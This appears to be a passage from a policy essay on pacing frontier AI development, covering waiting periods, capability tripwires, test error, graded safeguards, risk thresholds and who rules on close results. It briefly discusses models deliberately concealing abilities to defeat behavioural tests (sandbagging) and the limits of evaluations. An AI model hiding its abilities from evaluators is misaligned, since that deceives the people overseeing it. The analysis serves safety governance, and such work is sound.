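Some recent proposals are based on the size of the step between models rather than on a fixed level of capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for laws that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. He points out that this kind of self-improvement is a spectrum, from AI helping with routine tasks, such as writing code to filter data, to models building their successors with no human involvement. He wants "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes".

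Under the proposed rule, a company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the passage and supports the idea, but wants a longer wait and an international agreement to slow development.

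A waiting period alone doesn't set a limit. If the self-torturer had to wait a week before each turn of the dial, they would have more time to think but could still reach 1,000. The pause helps only if the company or a regulator uses it to look for problems and is willing to act on them.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that this is wholly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models remained before people lost control of AI, six 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

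Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also forecast a modest effect. They estimate that holding back each new model for 60 days would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one when the steps between models are small.

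Lifland predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. This broadly agrees with Gould and Bostock's result, but both forecasts use a model from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent. Lifland also assumes that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement. If it applied only to large steps, it would probably delay automation by less.

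The size of the reduction depends on the phrase "significantly greater capabilities", which is as vague as "significant help" and doesn't specify which model to compare against. Suppose a regulator makes the phrase precise by requiring a wait after any gain of ten points or more. A company has a model that scores 40 and has completed a wait. It then trains five more models, each scoring eight points higher than the last.

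| Score of new model | Gain over the previous model | Wait? | Gain over the last model that waited | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 8 | No | 8 | No |
| 56 | 8 | No | 16 | Yes |
| 64 | 8 | No | 8 | No |
| 72 | 8 | No | 16 | Yes |
| 80 | 8 | No | 8 | No |

If the rule compares each model with the previous one, the company gets from 40 to 80 without ever waiting. If it compares each model with the last one that completed a wait, the small gains add up and the company has to wait twice. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the LessWrong user annawang (2026) proposes the second kind of comparison. A family of models would fall under the rule once any saved copy was "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. The word "substantially" is still vague, but a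 developer could no longer avoid the rule by splitting a large advance into small ones.

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Taken literally, this covers even the smallest advance, so nobody has to decide how large a step is significant. But "the frontier" could mean Anthropic's own best model or the best from any company, and a new model might be better at mathematics but worse at writing code.

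Another option is to name a fixed model for comparison. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. The first few successors might be borderline cases, but as later models move further ahead of Opus 4.5, it will become obvious that the promise applies to them. If each model were compared with the one before it instead, every new model could be a borderline case.

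Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a series of fixed limits. As Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt "common limits" based on several measurements, including pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after its first stage of training. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This is close to Quinn's remedy, but with several stopping points instead of one. A company could not get past any of them by dividing an advance among many small releases.

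Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still produce a much more capable model by doing more reinforcement learning.

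## Where the tripwire should sit, and whether safeguards should be graded

A company has to choose the number at which safeguards start, whatever measure it uses for its limits. A worked example can show which considerations affect that number most. The example uses invented figures and applies the theories of vagueness in a way their authors did not.

### Acting at 44 instead of 60

Suppose full safeguards cost 100 units for each model, counting staff time, slower service and the harmless requests that filters block by mistake. A fully dangerous model, one that scores 80, does 1,000 units of expected harm if it has no safeguards. Assume for now that harm rises in proportion to the degree of danger and that full safeguards prevent all of it. The company should then switch them on when:

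degree of danger × 1,000 > 100

This is true when the degree is above 0.1, which means a score above 44. A tripwire at the midpoint of 60 would leave a model scoring 59 without safeguards, which would save 100 but allow expected harm of 475. The midpoint would be right only if full safeguards cost 500.

An epistemicist could reach the same number by different reasoning. Suppose a model does no harm below a sharp line and the full 1,000 above it, and the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. The chance that a model at 44 is over the line is 4 in 40, or 10%, so leaving it unguarded has an expected harm of 100. Smith's rule, which sets belief by the expected degree of truth, also gives 0.1 at that score.

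The routes give the same tripwire because the chance of being over the line rises at the same rate as the degree of danger. They can give different tripwires if the line is more likely to be near 60 than near the ends of the range. If the probability peaks at 60 and falls evenly to zero at 40 and 80, the chance of being over the line reaches 10% only at a score of about 49. But a degree theorist can also believe that danger rises slowly at first and faster towards the middle, and would then get 49 too. The tripwire's position therefore depends on the shape of the curve, and both theories allow either shape.

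A company that had promised never to leave a dangerous model unguarded would still need to start at 40.

### Measurement error, weak tests and growth

Real companies do not know a model's exact score. Suppose the test has random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of readings fall within 5 points of the true score. If all nearby true scores were equally likely before the test, the company should now act at a reading of about 43.2.

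Measurement error lowers the tripwire because errors in the two directions do not cancel out. If a reading of 43 is equally likely to mean a true score of 38 or 48, the degree of danger is either 0 or 0.2, and the average of 0.1 is just enough to justify safeguards. A model whose true score was certainly 43 would have a degree of only 0.075.

Suppose the test also understates every model's ability by 6 points. The company then has to lower its tripwire by 6 points, to 37.2. The model might also gain 5 points before the next test, through more training or better tools, so the company must act at 32.2 to have safeguards ready in time.

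| What the company allows for | Tripwire | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Graded danger and an exact score | 44 | – |
| A sharp line at an unknown point instead | 44 | 0 |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 | 43.2 | −0.8 |
| Testing that understates ability by 6 points | 37.2 | −6 |
| Growth of 5 points before the next test | 32.2 | −5 |

With these numbers, weak tests and growth lower the tripwire by 11 points, while replacing graded danger with an unknown line does not move it. A company with limited time would do better to improve its tests, or run them more often, than to settle what kind of vagueness "dangerous" has.

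The balance between the growth and error corrections depends on the assumptions. The growth correction is deliberately cautious. If the model improved steadily and the company only wanted to minimise its average loss until the next test, growth would lower the tripwire by about half as much. Random error matters more when the possible harm is greater. If the harm at full danger were 10,000 instead of 1,000, random error would lower the tripwire by about 5.5 points, from 40.4 with an exact score to about 34.9.

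### What a failed test shows

The six-point understatement represents a well-known problem called under-elicitation. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can certainly do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better prompts, extra training or better supporting software. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish lower bounds on ability and never upper ones. Results can therefore show "the latest point at which action must be taken", but not that it is safe to wait.

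Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On a software security benchmark, it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A correction of six percentage points would have been far too small to account for that increase.

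Such gaps can be larger than the differences between models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a METR finding that, on some multi-step tasks, how people set up the model changed the results much more than which version they used. Because attackers can make their own improvements after a release, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that companies publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they tried to draw out each ability. If anyone will be able to download the model, the company has to do this testing before release, because it can't control the model afterwards.

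The right correction differs between threats, and Google's reasoning would justify a larger one for weapons and cyberattacks than for AI research. Google accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than its own evaluators do, and says this calls for conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect others to try much harder than it does, and where it can also look at how far AI has sped up its own work.

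A company can estimate the correction only if it knows how hard attackers would try. Stelling and colleagues gave one developer half marks on this point. The developer listed techniques such as fine-tuning but did not explain why they were thorough enough or connect them to what real attackers might do.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability, so treating every result as an underestimate is cautious but not always accurate. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that developers can train a model on any task precise enough for a benchmark. The model may then do better on the benchmark than in messier real work. If the test on the example scale overstated ability by 6 points, the tripwire would rise from 43.2 to 49.2, before any allowance for growth.

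### When the gap varies

A fixed correction of 6 points works only if the gap is always about that size. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to think about gaps that vary. They treat the result of a set of tests as the highest level of danger that any test detects. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that this result falls at least g points short of the truth is:

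e^(−r × g)

Here r is the sensitivity of the tests, and the average shortfall is 1/r. If r is 1/6, the average shortfall is 6 points, as in the example. There is a 37% chance that the shortfall is greater than 6 points and a 5% chance that it is greater than 18, in which case a model with a true score of 62 would test below 44.

More sensitive tests shorten this tail. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing testing effort between tests close to the estimated frontier, which track normal progress, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how late a company can discover that a model has crossed a threshold.

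None of this helps much if a model deliberately hides an ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that such a model could behave exactly like one that lacks the ability, so behavioural tests can't put an upper bound on ability unless the model cooperates. Pushing the same model harder would not solve the problem, although a different evaluator might. The paper also predicts that adding random noise to a concealing model's weights would restore its unconcealed answers. If that works, it would be more useful than a wider margin, because a concealing model can score below its real ability by more than any fixed number of points.

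### The time until the next test

Google's alert thresholds are meant to leave a "safety buffer" for growth between assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the thresholds. On the example scale, a company whose models gain 5 points every three months could test every three months and act at 32.2. If it tested every six months, it would need to allow for 10 points of growth and act at 27.2.

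Anthropic faced this choice in 2024, when it lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six. It wanted to avoid rushed work, and it admitted that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step. A longer interval can be worthwhile if the extra time produces better tests. In the example, the better tests would have to reduce the understatement from 6 points to 1 just to keep the tripwire where it was.

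The size of the buffer is uncertain. Anthropic's earlier policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, but the company said in 2024 that its methods could not give "confident buffer predictions". It relied on rough predictions instead and thought the danger was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly.

Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a buffer can fail. The dangerous ability may follow its warning sign sooner than expected, in which case a wider buffer or more frequent tests would help. Or the ability and the sign may appear together, perhaps because one new training method produces both, in which case no tripwire based on the sign would give any notice.

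METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, would have a developer publish two sets of test scores. The "hazardous capability indicators" are its best estimate of how a model at the threshold would score. The "early warning thresholds" are lower scores, below which the developer is confident that its model has not reached the capability. In the example, these would be 44 and 32.2. Publishing both would let outsiders see how much of the developer's caution comes from its view of the danger and how much from its doubts about the tests.

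### Full strength or half strength

Suppose the company can now also choose half-strength safeguards that cost 50, instead of only full safeguards or none. These prevent all harm from a model whose degree of danger is 0.5 or less, but only half the harm from a fully dangerous one. For example, a filter might stop a careless attacker but not a patient one.

Suppose a company knows that its model scores 60. If harm is graded, half-strength safeguards stop all of it, and full safeguards waste 50. If harm instead arrives in a single step at an unknown score between 40 and 80, there is a 50% chance that the model can do the full 1,000 of harm. Half-strength safeguards would let through 500 in that case, which adds 250 to the expected harm.

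| How harm rises | No safeguards | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| In one step at an unknown score | 500 | 300 | 100 |

A company that is unsure whether harm rises gradually or in a step can assign a probability p to the step. At a score of 60, half-strength safeguards then cost 50 + 250p on average, while full safeguards cost 100. Full safeguards are cheaper when p is above 0.2, so half strength makes sense only if the company is at least 80% confident that harm rises gradually. At a score of 50, where a step, if there is one, would probably not have happened yet, 60% confidence is enough.

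Under these assumptions, graded safeguards save money only where harm may rise gradually. If the company were certain that harm rises in a single step, half-strength safeguards would never be the best choice. Having no safeguards would be cheapest below a score of 44, and full-strength safeguards would be cheapest above it. At 44, all three options would cost 100.

Full safeguards may also let some harm through. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent reading of the company's report, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. If full safeguards miss a fifth of the harm, they are worth slightly less, so in the calculation they start at 45 instead of 44. The more important change is at the top of the scale, where 200 units of harm would get past them. A company might need a further level there, where it withholds the model.

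### Harm does not follow from the word

The main objection to using any theory of vagueness here is that the meaning of "dangerous" cannot settle how harm rises with capability, which is a question of cause and effect.

"Tall" may apply to people by degrees, but a beam 188 cm above the floor hits people who are 189 cm tall and misses those who are 187 cm. A precise word can also be used where the underlying change is gradual. In many countries people legally become adults on their eighteenth birthday, although their judgement improves gradually for years before and after it. Studying the word would not show how the consequences change in either case.

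An epistemicist can therefore believe that harm rises smoothly, and a degree theorist can believe that it jumps. The earlier calculation also assumed that all the harm begins at the hidden line. This doesn't follow from epistemicism, in which the line's position depends on how people use the word "dangerous." A company would be wrong to reject graded safeguards on the grounds that "dangerous" has a sharp boundary, or to adopt them on the grounds that it applies by degrees.

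The evidence is mixed on whether harm from AI rises gradually or suddenly as capabilities grow. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) repeats an earlier objection that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which suggests that harm is graded. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its work on misaligned models that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". For weapons, whether harm rises gradually or suddenly depends largely on whether most potential attackers lack the same skill.

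A company could research whether harm is graded before choosing. In the example, at a score of 60, learning the answer for certain would be worth at most 40, reached when the chance of a step was exactly 0.2. If the company already thought a step was likely, it would choose full strength, and the research would rarely change that decision.

### When degrees of danger can stand in for harm

A company that has no good estimates of harm might instead use reviewers' judgements of how clearly a model counts as dangerous. This can work if reviewers judge by expected harm, rather than by how impressive the model seems or how closely it resembles famous examples, and if a degree of 0 corresponds to little or no added harm.

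The degrees must rise in proportion to harm as well as put the models in the right order. Suppose harm rises with the square of the degree, because the last few abilities matter most. The harm from a model of degree 0.5 would then be 250 instead of 500, and the company should act at about 53 instead of 44, even though the order of the models would be the same.

To check for this, a company could ask one group of reviewers how clearly each of twenty imaginary models counts as dangerous, and ask a separate group of threat specialists how much harm each would do. If the two sets of answers rose proportionally, the degrees would be a reasonable substitute for the harm estimates. But a company that trusted the specialists' estimates could use them directly, so the degrees are most useful when specialists can assess only a few models.

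### From acceptable risk to a score

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose starting from harm instead. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable, to help set their capability thresholds. Under American aviation rules, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, safety-critical industries usually judge harm by its severity and likelihood, while AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds alone.

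The method has three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and make that the capability threshold.

On the example scale, suppose a company will accept a yearly chance of up to 1 in 10,000 that its model contributes to an attack that kills thousands of people. In its risk model, that chance rises evenly from zero at a score of 40 to 1 in 1,000 at a score of 80. The company can then calculate that the risk reaches its limit at 44 without deciding what "dangerous" means.

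The method also makes companies consider how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, which can make thresholds too strict if attackers are rare or defences are good. Measuring every threat in the same unit would help companies avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. A limit set in advance is also harder to reinterpret when a profitable model exceeds it.

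The weakness is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. In the example, if the true chance of an attack at a score of 80 is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, the threshold should be at 40.4, and if it is 1 in 10,000, the threshold should be at 80. A tenfold error in either direction therefore moves the threshold across almost the entire range. The cost calculation has the same weakness, because its figure of 1,000 for full danger is also an estimate of risk.

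People also disagree about which risks are acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the highest acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A company could choose a convenient limit from this range, or produce a low estimate to stay under a strict one. Regulators could make low estimates harder to arrange by requiring separate assessors for each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor could easily aim for a particular total.

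Breaking a risk into parts can also make disagreements easier to locate. Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which connect many smaller probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Their case study is phishing, where criminals trick people with fake messages. A network could include how convincing AI makes the messages, how well it personalises them and how many more of them criminals can send. A critic could then dispute one of these figures without rejecting the whole estimate. The final estimate will still be unreliable if most of the inputs are guesses.

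Koessler and colleagues think that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. If a model's estimated risk exceeds the limit, for instance, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run further tests. Capability thresholds would remain the main trigger for safeguards. This seems right while risk estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, although where to draw the line is still a matter of judgement.

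### How many levels

If harm is graded, the company in the example can do better with two levels of safeguards than with one. Suppose the harm that half-strength safeguards miss rises evenly from zero at a score of 60 to 500 at a score of 80. With an exact score, the cheapest policy is to apply half-strength safeguards from 42 and full-strength safeguards from 62. Compared with a single line at 44, this policy saves 50 on every model scoring from 44 to 60, and the saving then shrinks to zero at 62. The saving disappears if telling the levels apart costs more than 50 per model, or if harm turns out to rise in a single step rather than gradually.

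Many industries already use two levels. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 that a plant kills a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between them, operators typically have to reduce the risk until further measures would cost "grossly" more than they are worth. Operators in this middle band stay under pressure to improve, but they don't all have to take the same measures. However, "grossly" is vague, and critics have complained about this kind of wording.

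AI frameworks are beginning to add levels, as in the proposal for warning levels between Anthropic's two biological thresholds. Google's lower tier requires an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and its higher tier also requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Anthropic says it "may be sensible" to supplement its threshold for automated research with earlier or more easily measured thresholds that carry less demanding requirements.

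Companies could also grade safeguards by user. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that current frameworks cover what developers must do as capability rises, but give little guidance on who may use the resulting models. A company might give vetted biologists abilities that it blocks for the public. If this reduced the cost of full safeguards from 100 to 60, the company could start them at 42.4 instead of 44. However, vetting takes work, and someone could steal an approved user's account.

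### When to switch safeguards off

A company also has to decide whether to lift safeguards at the same score that triggers them. With a single tripwire at 32.2 and the random errors in the example, a model whose scores average 32.2 would test above the line half the time and below it the other half. Safeguards could then go on and off even though the model hadn't changed.

Thermostats avoid this by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Similarly, the company could start safeguards at 32.2 but end them only after a reading below 22.2, two standard deviations lower. For the same model, the chance that a single test would wrongly end them falls from 50% to about 2%. But a model whose reading fell from 33 to 25 would keep its safeguards, at a cost of 100, even though a new model with the same reading would have none.

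The earlier reading is also evidence, which helps justify this difference in treatment. But the difference can make companies reluctant to switch safeguards on. A company that expects never to get rid of them has a reason to dispute the first high result, or to delay the test that might produce it.

Anthropic has chosen not to set a point at which its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons switch off, and says it will maintain "equally or more robust measures over time". Google, by contrast, may accept weaker security for a model if similar public models already have it. This saves money where strong protection would achieve little, but it makes the switching-off point depend on what competitors do, and they may be making the same comparison.

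### Who rules on close results

The company pays for the safeguards, while most of the harm would fall on other people. In the example, a company that counted only a tenth of the harm would count 100 units at full danger instead of 1,000, and would have no reason to act before 80. A reviewer who counted all the harm but ignored the cost of safeguards would make the opposite mistake and act at 40. Changing who decides can therefore move the tripwire across the whole range, even if everyone agrees about the model.

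Google leaves the decision to an internal "governance function". METR's template sends each report to a company committee and an outside organisation, which together make the final decision about which abilities they can rule out. Anthropic's policy suggests that the best long-term arrangement is for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of early policies, found that developers said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which is a much weaker commitment.

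An outside reviewer can influence a developer's decision without a veto. After METR reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published its original review and an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR also promised a further review if the public version of the report differed in ways that mattered to its opinions. Readers could see what METR's criticism had changed, although Anthropic still made the decision.

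Giving outsiders the final word would reduce the conflict of interest, but they need access to secret information and time to understand it, and a slow decision is expensive for a company waiting to release a model. A company could compromise by involving them only when a result is close to the tripwire. If the tripwire were at 32.2, the company might automatically apply safeguards to any model above 37, release any model below 27 without safeguards, and send the rest to an outside panel. The limits of this middle band would have to be numbers, because otherwise the company could avoid the panel by deciding that a result was not close.

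### The burden of proof

A policy needs a default for when the evidence is inconclusive. Some rules require proof of danger before safeguards start, and others require proof of safety before a company may go without them. If the unknown line is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80, each standard of proof corresponds to a score.

| Rule | Score at which safeguards start |
|---|---|
| Act only when danger is 95% certain | 78 |
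| Act when danger is more likely than not | 60 |
| Act unless the company is 90% sure that the model is safe | 44 |

The example supports the last rule, because its losses make safeguards worth having once the chance of danger exceeds 10%. The 95% standard resembles that of a criminal trial, where a mistaken conviction is usually thought worse than a mistaken acquittal. In the example, failing to act on a real danger is the worse mistake, with a loss of 1,000 compared with 100 for needless safeguards.

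METR's template requires a developer to act unless it has "reasonably strong evidence" that a model lacks a hazardous ability. Anthropic's recommendations require a "strong argument" for safety once a model reaches a threshold. One of Google's lower-tier levels applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control.

Tests provide only lower bounds on a model's abilities, so strictly ruling one out may be impossible. If developers had to do so, every capable model would need full safeguards forever, and the tripwire would have no purpose. Under METR's template, a developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability by showing that it fails easier tasks that anyone with the ability could do, even after fine-tuning and a serious effort to help it. The developer can sometimes also argue that the model is weaker overall than one that evaluators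 have already cleared. These arguments work well for models far below a threshold but become harder to make as models approach it.

The default matters most for the strongest models. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the company's threshold for AI research, but Zinner notes that this finding was uncertain. The same finding would have been enough to avoid any new safeguards if the rule had required proof that the model met the threshold, but could have triggered them if the rule had required the company to show that the model did not.
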